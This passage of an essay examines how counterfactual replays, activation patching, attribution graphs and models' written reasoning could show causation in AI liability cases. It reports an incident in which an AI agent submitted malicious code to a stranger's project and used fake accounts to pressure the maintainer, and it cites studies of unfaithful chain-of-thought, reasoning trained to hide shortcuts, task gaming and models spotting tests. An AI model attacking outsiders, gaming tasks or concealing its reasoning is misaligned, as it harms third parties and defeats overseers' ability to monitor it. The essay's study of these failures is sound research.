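The last assumption is that the model is stable over time, responds in a consistent direction as a feature changes, and has only two outcomes. Barocas and colleagues describe a lending model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Similarly, software that detects a parked car in a slightly brighter frame might miss it again in a much brighter one. There are also rarely only two outcomes. If the car had braked late and hit the Tahoe at 20 miles per hour, it would still have crashed, but Benavides Leon might have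 lived.

Barocas and colleagues are especially concerned about the power of whoever chooses the explanation. US credit rules have long required lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and official guidance from 1985 lets them compare an applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, and the lender can choose whichever suits it. A lawsuit offers some protection because the other side can present its own counterfactual, but that protection is weak when only the manufacturer can run the software. Its expert can search through all the changes that would have made the car brake and tell the jury only about the one that concerns the driver.

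### From the input to the defendant's conduct

The brake example has several true counterfactuals, and they bear on liability in different ways.

| Change | Brake score | Threshold | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| Camera reading up by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Radar reading up by 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Camera at its clear-day value, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Radar at its clear-day value, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
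| Threshold lowered to 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 | Yes |

Restoring either sensor to its clear-day reading makes the car brake, so both low readings are but-for causes of the failure. This result is firmer than the attributions, which divided the blame differently with each baseline. But a low camera reading matters to liability only if someone should have prevented it, for example by fitting a better camera or switching the system off in poor light. The plaintiff then has to show what the better camera would have recorded, and the counterfactual about the reading becomes one step in an argument about the carmaker's choice.

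A designer chose the threshold but not the conditions that night. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 changes the defendant's conduct and keeps those conditions the same, which is the comparison a jury usually needs in a claim for negligence or defective design. Many American states also expect the plaintiff in a design case to propose a reasonable alternative design.

Showing that a threshold of 0.35 would have prevented this crash does not show that it would have been a reasonable choice. Suppose the carmaker's logs contain 1,000 approaches to stopped vehicles, and the software misses 40 of them with a threshold of 0.5 but only 10 with a threshold of 0.35. Over the same period, the lower threshold increases needless hard braking from 20 times to 300. It would therefore add 30 necessary stops and 280 needless ones, some of which might cause a rear-end collision. These figures are invented, but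 a jury would need real figures of this kind to judge whether the lower threshold would have been reasonable.

Suppose a detection system gave a victim a score of 0.4 and missed them because its threshold was higher. Any threshold up to 0.4 would have saved the victim. After almost any missed detection, an expert can find some setting that would have prevented it. Such a counterfactual can establish causation, but in hindsight it is easy to overlook how little it shows about whether the original setting was a defect.

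### When two faults are each enough

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient on their own. Suppose the car has the 0.5 threshold and also a filter, written by another company, that ignores stationary objects at speeds above 60 miles per hour. Lowering only the threshold does not help because the filter still discards the Tahoe, and removing only the filter does not help because the score is still too low. An expert could test each change separately and truthfully testify that neither would have prevented the crash.

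The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2005 that handles such cases. Roughly, a factor is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other circumstances, provided that this change alone would not have prevented the outcome. If the threshold is lowered, the car still fails to brake, but removing the filter as well would make it brake, so the filter is a cause. By the same test, the threshold is also a cause. Halpern later revised the definition so that the threshold and the filter together are the cause and each is a part of it.

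American courts reach a similar result by making an exception to the but-for test. The textbook example is a house destroyed by two merging fires, either of which would have burned it down alone. If one company had made both design choices, the jury would not need the exception, because it could compare the car with one in which both choices were different. Halpern and Pearl's definition is most useful when each of two defendants can blame the other. It still requires an agreed model of how the parts of the system affect one another, and experts can disagree about that model. The definition also counts the darkness as a cause, so a jury cannot use it to decide which cause was somebody's fault.

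### Replaying a real failure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what AI models can do. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Some of the AI agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the attack caused no real-world harm, but treated it as serious and investigated why it happened.

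*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced words, such as "personas", that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The model resumed its task from the edited summary 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Another program supplied simulated responses, so nothing reached the internet.

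After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. The researchers then added a section saying that the maintainers were real outsiders and that the model must not attack them. With that instruction, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is close to what a jury would want to know if the maintainer had been harmed and had sued the testers for failing to rule out attacks on outsiders. It compares two versions of the testers' conduct, with the rest of the situation held as constant as the researchers could manage. The combined effect of the 16 clarifications is less useful to a jury. The researchers varied them in random groups and averaged the results, so a jury could learn little from it about any single fact.

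No replay is needed to see the effect of another change in the testers' conduct. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. Without a connection, the model could not have reached the maintainer, whatever its instructions.

### Why the answer can be a probability

A car's vision software usually gives the same output for the same recorded frame, so one replay can show whether a given change would have prevented an error. A language model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge after a few words and end very differently. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's exercise, a rate that no single run could have revealed.

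The but-for question then becomes a comparison of two rates. Let *p*₁ be the rate of harm with what the defendant actually did and *p*₀ the rate with the conduct the plaintiff says was required. The share of harmful runs that the change would have prevented is at least

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

This figure is a minimum because the change might also cause harm in some runs that would otherwise have been safe, which would hide part of its benefit. In the replay, *p*₁ was 25 out of 25 and *p*₀ was 3 out of 25, so the instruction would have prevented 88 per cent of the attacks. That is well over half, so a civil jury could find that the instruction would, more likely than not, have prevented this attack. With only 25 runs, the true attack rate after the instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the conclusion would be the same across that range.

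Smaller effects are harder to apply to individual cases. If a reminder reduced harmful runs from 9 in 43 to 6 in 43, it would prevent a third of the harm over many runs, but these rates alone would not show that any particular victim would more likely than not have been spared. Some American courts have faced the same problem with toxic substances, and have asked whether exposure more than doubled the risk of the disease.

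How often a change prevents an error can also depend on small details of the change. In a separate investigation of four other incidents, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 with a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. An expert who testified that "a reminder would have stopped it" would be right about a reminder placed last, but probably wrong about one placed three turns earlier.

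A lucky outcome can also mislead factfinders in the defendant's favour. Another model in that investigation broke into outside systems and stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop was weaker evidence of good judgement than it seemed.

These replays are still experiments on an imitation of the event. They begin after the model has started on a harmful course, so they cannot show what a warning at the outset would have done. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so their rates are higher than the rate of completed attacks. The models sometimes detect the imitation. The team left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of its main replay results because it reasoned so often that its surroundings were simulated. The possibility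 came up in only 9 per cent of Mythos 5's replay runs.

### When the deployed version no longer exists

AISI could replay the incident because it had the transcript and Anthropic's model was still available. But Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, and makers of cars and chatbots also update theirs. Wachter and colleagues have suggested that lenders should grant the loan to anyone who makes the change a counterfactual recommended, even if the model has since changed. That helps a future applicant, but there is no equivalent for a crash that has already happened.

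Replaying an accident on the current version of a model, instead of the version involved, can give a very different answer. Järviniemi and colleagues tested models in 100 invented scenarios like the original incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. A defendant who replayed the accident on the newer model could honestly report that the behaviour almost never occurs. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

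Replaying an error faithfully requires the model's learned values, the surrounding code, the settings and the recorded inputs. In US federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep such data. If it doesn't, and the data are lost and can't be replaced, the judge may order measures to make up for the disadvantage to the other side. Before telling jurors to assume that the lost data were unfavourable to the party, the judge must first find that it meant to deprive the other side of them.

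Some counterfactuals can be tested even after the software is lost. If the car had recorded its brake score of 0.4, an expert could show, without running the model, that a threshold of 0.35 would have triggered the brakes. To find out whether a cleaner camera image would have raised the score, the expert would need the software that was in the car that night.

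## Can a look inside the model, or its own account, show the cause?

An expert who has the software that was in the car can go beyond editing the camera frame by running the network, changing a number partway through its calculation and seeing whether the car then brakes. Mechanistic interpretability depends on experiments of this kind. When the system that failed is a language model, the expert may also have text to read, because many such models produce written reasoning before they act and will produce an answer when a lawyer asks why they acted as they did.

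### Copying a value from one run into another

As a network processes an input, each of its internal units produces a number, called an activation. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out where the model deals with the landmark, a researcher would:

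1. choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in";
2. run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations;
3. run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one group of activations, such as the output of one layer, with the saved ones;
4. check whether the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
5. repeat the test for every other group.

If the answer changes, the overwritten activations carry information about the landmark. Setting the same activations to zero would be a cruder test, because it could also disrupt how the model processes English.

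The brake example works the same way if the radar and camera readings are values that the network computes on the way to its brake score. The radar and camera readings were 0.2 and 0.4 on the crash night and 0.9 and 0.8 on the clear day, and the car brakes if the larger reading reaches 0.5. An expert can copy clear-day values into the crash run or crash values into the clear-day run. The last column of the table shows a different car, whose score is the smaller reading, so it brakes only if both sensors detect the obstacle.

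| Value copied | Into | Score = larger reading | Score = smaller reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | crash run | 0.4, no braking | 0.2, no braking |
| Clear-day radar, 0.9 | crash run | 0.9, brakes | 0.4, no braking |
| Clear-day camera, 0.8 | crash run | 0.8, brakes | 0.2, no braking |
| None | clear-day run | 0.9, brakes | 0.8, brakes |
| Crash radar, 0.2 | clear-day run | 0.8, brakes | 0.2, no braking |
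| Crash camera, 0.4 | clear-day run | 0.9, brakes | 0.4, no braking |

In the original car, either clear-day reading restores braking, and neither crash reading alone prevents it. The plaintiff's expert could copy the good radar reading into the crash run and testify that the radar caused the failure. The carmaker's expert could copy the bad radar reading into the clear-day run and testify that the radar made no difference. Both would be reporting their experiments correctly. In the second car, the results are reversed.

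To decide but-for causation, factfinders consider what would have changed the crash that happened, so the plaintiff's expert ran the more relevant test. The carmaker's test shows that the car can cope with one bad reading in good conditions, which is some evidence of the design's quality but little evidence about this crash.

The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. Heimersheim and Nanda say the first kind of test shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second shows which are necessary to maintain it. In those terms, a good radar reading was sufficient for braking but not necessary. A juror who heard that the radar "was not necessary" might conclude that it was not a but-for cause, although the bad reading was one.

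Researchers often report how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes. Patching in the clear-day radar closes all of it, taking the score from 0.4 to 0.9, and patching in the clear-day camera closes 80 per cent. These figures add up to 180 per cent, so a jury could not use them to divide the blame.

### What a patch can miss

A patch identifies only the parts of a model that process the difference between the two runs. If the expert compares the crash with the ordinary night, when the readings were 0.6 and 0.4, copying the radar reading restores braking and copying the camera reading changes nothing. The choice of comparison matters for much the same reason as the choice of baseline for Shapley values.

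The position of the patched component matters too. Copying the clear-day brake score into the crash run would restore braking perfectly, but that score already reflects everything the earlier parts of the network computed correctly. From this result, an expert might blame the last component for an error that began earlier in the network.

Some language models also have backup components, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An expert who disabled a component and saw only a small change could therefore seriously underestimate what it normally does.

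*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subtler problem, in which patching one direction within a group of activations, instead of whole components, can produce an illusion. Suppose part of a car's network outputs two numbers. The first is 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would trigger the brakes if it reached 0.5, but in ordinary driving it is always 0. On the clear day the pair is (1, 0), and on the crash night it is (0, 0).

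Patching the first number does nothing, because the rest of the network ignores it. Patching the second does nothing either, because it was 0 both times. But an expert can also patch along the diagonal, which changes both numbers equally. Matching the crash pair's position along that diagonal to the clear-day pair's turns the crash pair into (0.5, 0.5). The car then brakes because the patch has activated a pathway that ordinary driving never uses, but the expert wrongly concludes that the network stores its detection of obstacles along the diagonal.

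In 2024, Wu and colleagues defended a method open to this criticism, arguing that researchers can still use its explanations to predict and control what the model does. That is a fair defence for engineers, and it could help a plaintiff show that the carmaker had a workable fix. But it does not help with specific causation, because a pathway that was dormant on the night cannot explain the crash.

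*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes four results that together are strong evidence for a circuit, meaning a group of components that together produce a behaviour. Patching the circuit restores the behaviour, disabling it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to examples that the researchers did not use to find the circuit. If parts are redundant, as in the original car, the expert would have to disable both sensors together to destroy the behaviour.

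An expert with results like these could properly testify that changing a named component in this version of the software, on this recorded input, would have made the car brake. Testimony that the component caused the crash would also need evidence that the component's value that night was a fault.

### Features and attribution graphs

Patching tells an expert where something happens in a network but not what the numbers there represent. Individual units are hard to label because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it to minimise

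$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(a)$$

Here *x* is the original activations, *a* is the strength of each feature, and *x̂* is the approximation of *x* rebuilt from the features. *S*(*a*) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text or images that activate it most. A feature might respond to legal citations, for example, or to parked cars.

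Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a related tool to follow a language model's computation from prompt to answer. They trained features to imitate some of the model's layers, then replaced those layers with the imitation to build what they call a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases. The test included only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

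To study one prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features missed, so that the outputs match exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are words and active features and the arrows show how strongly each node contributes to the next. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote that word's first letter.

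"National" has almost no influence in that graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention, the mechanism by which a language model selects which earlier words to use. The method traces the information that attention moves but does not explain why attention moved it. If a chatbot harmed someone because it selected the wrong sentence from a long document, the graph might leave out the step the jury wanted explained.

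The full graphs are too large to read. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20 per cent. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. In the companion paper on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a way to "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

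Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact match of outputs does not prove that the replacement works the way the model does. They therefore strengthened or suppressed features and checked whether the original model responded as the graph predicted. It generally did, with some deviations. This check would be the most valuable part of the work in court, because without it a witness could only describe the replacement. A witness who had done it could say that suppressing a group of features changed the harmful output, and that those features therefore contributed to it.

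The tools Anthropic released for such work apply to models whose learned values are public. For any other model, a plaintiff would need to get the values from the defendant and then pay to train the features.

### Do the labels mean anything?

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by scrambling the network, and other researchers have run a similar test on features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, including some with random values. Researchers commonly score features by having an AI system label each one, then measuring how well the label predicts when the feature is active. Such scores did not separate the trained networks from the random ones.

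A feature that responds to one word may be genuine in both trained and random networks, because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. But a label that reads well is not evidence that the model learned or used the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether trained autoencoders do better than random substitutes, which was still an open question in 2026.

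An expert might tell a jury that the software had a "parked car" feature that was inactive before the crash. That claim would be persuasive but weakly supported. The expert should at least show how the feature responded to many other parked cars and how increasing its activation affected the braking.

### Several explanations that all fit

Two different explanations of the same model may both pass strict causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first without second" and "second without first".

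In one search, the researchers looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly on their own, then for logical steps that matched the activity in those parts. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. In the other, they started with two candidate recipes and looked for places in the network where the activations responded to interventions exactly as the recipe's steps did. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each recipe. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

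They then repeated the experiment with other networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

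These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. In a somewhat larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still did not narrow the options to one.

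One reply is that explanations need not be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and this has not discredited mechanics. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change that behaviour.

How far this reply works in court depends on what the parties dispute. If every surviving explanation predicts that the car would have braked with a different threshold, the jury can ignore the differences between them. But suppose one company supplied the part of the network that processes images and another supplied the part that combines the sensors. If one explanation places the faulty step in the first part and an equally good one places it in the second, the choice between them decides who pays. An expert who hasn't looked for rival explanations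 could honestly say that one fits all the tests, but not that it is the only one that does.

### The state of the research in 2026

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) surveyed the field, with Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the senior advisers. They start from the view that people "do not understand how [neural networks] work" and ask whether mechanistic research makes models safer. Their answer is cautious because explanations are often incomplete and hard to extend to larger models, and understanding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

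The survey also notes that some features never become active, some duplicate others, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. If a feature central to an expert's explanation disappeared on a second training run, the other side would want the jury to know. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of the whole approach, and recommend using the approach alongside tests of behaviour.

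This suggests using mechanistic work in litigation roughly as engineers use saliency maps, to find a hypothesis that a more direct experiment can confirm. One advantage over saliency maps is that the expert can intervene on the mechanism itself.

### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It resembles a witness's notes from the time of the event, and a jury may find it easier to follow than an attribution graph. The model did produce this text, but the text may not contain the reasons for the answer. Researchers have tested this by giving models a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

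*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives a typical design. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a line added in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a different option. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it.

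Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), made this kind of test well known. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), it found that models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) found higher rates in its tests of 12 reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced the answer (69.7 per cent). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

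The improvement may be partly real, but the studies used different models, and the rate depends heavily on how the text is judged. In *Lie to Me*, the average was 69.7 per cent when an AI judge scored the text and 82.6 per cent under a second procedure. Of two OLMo models, the judge scored the larger one higher (81.0 per cent against 56.9), while the second procedure scored it lower (71.9 per cent against 80.2). An expert who quoted one such figure as the error rate of written reasoning would be overclaiming. By either measure, the reasoning often left out something that had changed the answer.

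Models can also learn to omit such things. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems that came with hints, 75 per cent of them correct. The model learned to follow the hints, even the wrong ones, and seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method made the model mention the hints substantially more often, which suggests that the omission is not inevitable.

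Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's written steps omit a hint it was given. Any summary of a long calculation leaves things out, and a hint can influence the answer through the written steps without being named in them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes this case with three fairly small models, and argues that simply searching the text for the hint can mislead. Finding the hint can mislead too, because according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model that always mentions the hint may still write other steps that had no effect on its answer.

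"Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity" tests whether each written step in a model's reasoning is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient. It applies the method to 16 leading models, including several whose internals are not public. The method requires only ordinary access to the model, so a plaintiff could use it without obtaining the defendant's files. The paper also cites work in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect once the reasoning was 70 to 85 per cent complete. If that pattern held in a particular case, the closing lines of the reasoning, which a jury might take as the model's conclusion, would have been written after the outcome was settled.

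In a hypothetical injury case, a hospital's chat assistant tells a man with chest pain to wait until morning, and he dies. Its reasoning mentions his age and normal pulse, but not a receptionist's note in his file that says "probably a pulled muscle". An expert runs the assistant 50 times with the note, and it gives the fatal advice 45 times. In 50 runs without the note, it gives that advice 5 times. On these invented figures, removing the note would have prevented at least 89 per cent of the fatal answers, by the formula applied to the AISI replay. The assistant's reasoning did not help the expert find the note, and its failure to mention the note does not rebut the experiment.

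The written reasoning still has some value as evidence. A witness could properly testify that the model wrote these words before it acted, and that it had access to any fact they mention. If the assistant had written that the pain might be a heart attack, the hospital could hardly argue that the system was unable to detect that possibility. But the witness could not properly claim, from the text alone, that the stated reasons were the real ones or that nothing else mattered.

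### When training changes what the model writes

A developer can make a model's written reasoning less informative without meaning to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give an example from Google, where a penalty for getting a good score without doing the task properly accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

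Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

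Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a lawsuit, an expert would therefore need to know how the developer trained the model before relying on a transcript that contains nothing suspicious, and the defendant may be the only party with that information.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning to a surprising degree. Cheng (2026) points out in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro still does better on a test of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. It lists finding out what happened in an incident as one of the purposes of oversight.

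However, if a task is too difficult for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, the information it needs must be somewhere in the text. Google DeepMind's safety researchers rely on this argument in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), but they add that it does not show that people can understand the information. In practice, models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from ordinary text. The argument is least useful for decisions a model can make without writing out any steps, which may well include a chatbot's bad advice.

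### Asking the model why

A model's explanation after the event is weaker evidence than reasoning it wrote beforehand. The model normally reads the transcript and generates a likely explanation, much as an outsider would. Even within a single answer, a model's account can be false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but demonstrably used one.

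Researchers have also caught a model working backwards from an answer. In a mathematical example discussed in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the forum version of Anthropic's announcement of its circuit research, Claude started from a suggested answer and then found steps that led to it. The steps looked like a derivation, so an examiner could have detected the problem only by looking inside the model or by changing the suggested answer and seeing the steps change with it.

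A model's accurate statement about its action does not explain why the model took it. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 usually agreed that its attack was harmful when the researchers asked, but it kept attacking. Barez and colleagues cover research on training models to report on their own internal states and discuss procedures for validating such reports against other evidence. Until a developer has validated a model this way, the model's explanation of its action is a hypothesis for an expert to test.

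Testing for a cause can be quite simple. *Why do models task game* varied the conditions, instead of relying on models' explanations, to test whether models that game their tasks are following a crude habit, misreading their instructions or responding to what they believe about the situation. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether partial success earned points. An expert could testify about these results in the same terms as any other experimental results.

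If the company has replaced the model by the time a lawyer asks why it failed, the answer will come from a different system reading the old transcript.

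## Do these explanations meet the Daubert standard?

An expert who wants to show a jury a saliency map, a replay with an altered input or an experiment on a model's internals must first persuade the judge that the testimony is reliable. No leading decision applies Rule 702 to a saliency map or a SHAP analysis. Most such orders never reach an appeals court, so a trial judge may have ruled on one without attracting much notice. Lawyers must therefore predict the result from the *Daubert* factors and rulings on older kinds of expert evidence.

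### Testing and peer review

In *Daubert* the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone can test the expert's theory and whether anyone has. Counterfactuals do well on this factor because producing one requires running a test. Suppose an expert erases a reflection from the recorded frame, sees the car brake, and testifies that the reflection hid the parked Tahoe from the software. The other side can repeat the experiment, and the two sides can then argue about whether the edited frame is realistic and whether the expert ran the right version of the software.

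Activation patching is also an experiment. An expert who reports only that copying in an activation value from a clear day made the car brake is reporting a test result. If the expert also labels the patched component, for example as a "parked car detector", that label needs its own tests.

Researchers have tested saliency methods extensively, with discouraging results. Some maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing when used to predict how a model would respond to a change. Even a map from a method that passed the randomization test would fall far short of establishing why the car did not brake.

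In a *Daubert* footnote, the Court distinguished consistency, meaning that a method gives the same result each time, from validity, meaning that the result supports what the expert says it supports. It tied admissibility to validity. Two analysts who calculate exact Shapley values with the same baseline will get the same numbers, so the method is consistent, but an expert who offers those numbers as the cause of a crash must still prove that the method is valid for that purpose.

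Peer-reviewed research can also count for or against admitting an explanation. The appeals court in the STRmix case counted more than 50 articles in the program's favour. SHAP has a far larger literature, but much of it documents how SHAP misleads, and a cross-examiner could quote it. Research on model internals has a different weakness, because AI companies publish much of it on their own websites. The Supreme Court did not treat publication as essential, since some sound ideas are too new or too specialised for a journal. An expert who relied on an unpublished technique would probably need to show that other teams had reproduced it.

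### Two error rates

The model's error rate is how often the software gets the answer wrong, while the explanation method's error rate is how often the method identifies the wrong cause of a mistake. Lawyers can easily confuse the two, but a low error rate for the model does not support the explanation.

In the invented logs from the brake example, the software missed 40 of 1,000 stopped vehicles, an error rate of 4 per cent. A carmaker can measure this because anyone can look at a recording and see whether a vehicle was there. To measure a saliency method's error rate on the same logs, the carmaker would have to know the true cause of each miss. It seldom does, and engineers who already knew the cause would have little use for the method. A judge told that "the error rate" is 4 per cent could easily mistake the software's error rate for the saliency method's and conclude that the explanation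 is 96 per cent reliable.

The laboratories that tested STRmix knew whose DNA was in each sample because they had mixed the samples themselves. Engineers can test an explanation method in a similar way by planting faults. They might degrade the radar reading in 100 simulated approaches and the camera reading in 100 others, then run the method on all 200. If it identifies the right sensor in 80 cases from each group, its error rate on planted faults is 20 per cent.

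Even a method that is right four times out of five could be wrong most of the times it blames the radar. Suppose that in real traffic the camera causes 900 of every 1,000 misses and the radar causes 100. The method would correctly blame the radar for 80 of the radar misses and wrongly blame it for 180 of the camera misses. Only 80 of those 260 findings, or 31 per cent, would be right, so an expert who relied on one to testify that the radar failed would more likely than not be wrong. Real errors can also have causes that the testers did not think to plant.

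Part of the error rate for counterfactuals is easy to find. If a car's software always gives the same output for the same frame, repeating the test will give the same answer, so there is almost no error on the narrow question of whether a given change makes the car brake. With a language model, the uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs, and a statistician can calculate it, as in the AISI replay. Neither estimate covers the chance that the replay differs from the original event in a way that matters.

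An error rate is harder to define for claims about a model's internals, because it presupposes a right answer. Méloux and colleagues found dozens of circuits in one tiny network that all passed their tests. An expert could still measure how often intervening on a component has the effect the explanation predicts, and a judge could reasonably insist on that figure.

An explanation can be admissible even without a figure for the method's error rate. *Daubert* refers to the "known or potential" rate of error, and judges may give this factor little weight where it fits the evidence poorly. But the proponent still has to establish reliability, so the less an expert can say about how often a method is wrong, the stronger the evidence on the other factors has to be.

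### Standards and general acceptance

A national association of laboratories had issued standards for programs like STRmix. Guidance on AI explanations is much looser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles for explainable AI in 2021, including that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. An analyst could not work out from that principle which baseline to use or how large a patch to slide over a photograph. The checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose would make those choices visible, but courts cannot treat a proposal as a standard the field already follows.

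General acceptance depends on what a method is used for. Engineers widely accept saliency maps as a way to find things to investigate, but that doesn't show that they accept them as proof of why a particular error happened. Most of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed had often seen such methods disagree with each other. By contrast, changing one condition and observing what happens is about as widely accepted as any method in science or engineering.

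In *Kumho Tire*, the Supreme Court addressed this difference between a method and a particular use of it. The expert, Dennis Carlson, argued that if an owner had not overloaded or underinflated a tyre, a defect must have made its tread separate. He looked for four signs of such misuse and blamed a defect unless he found at least two. The tyre in the case was about five years old, with bald patches and two badly repaired punctures. Carlson could not say whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

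The Court accepted that an expert may learn a lot by looking at and feeling a tyre, but it considered whether Carlson's way of doing so could support a conclusion about this tyre. It found no indication that other experts used his rule of two signs out of four. By the same reasoning, a judge should ask whether SHAP, with this baseline and this background data, can support the opinion that the radar caused this crash, and not only whether SHAP is a respected tool.

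An expert in a software case might also be tempted to reason by elimination, as Carlson did, ruling out the driver and the brakes and then blaming the neural network without any direct evidence that it was at fault. That argument is only as strong as the grounds for ruling out the other causes.

### The gap between the data and the opinion

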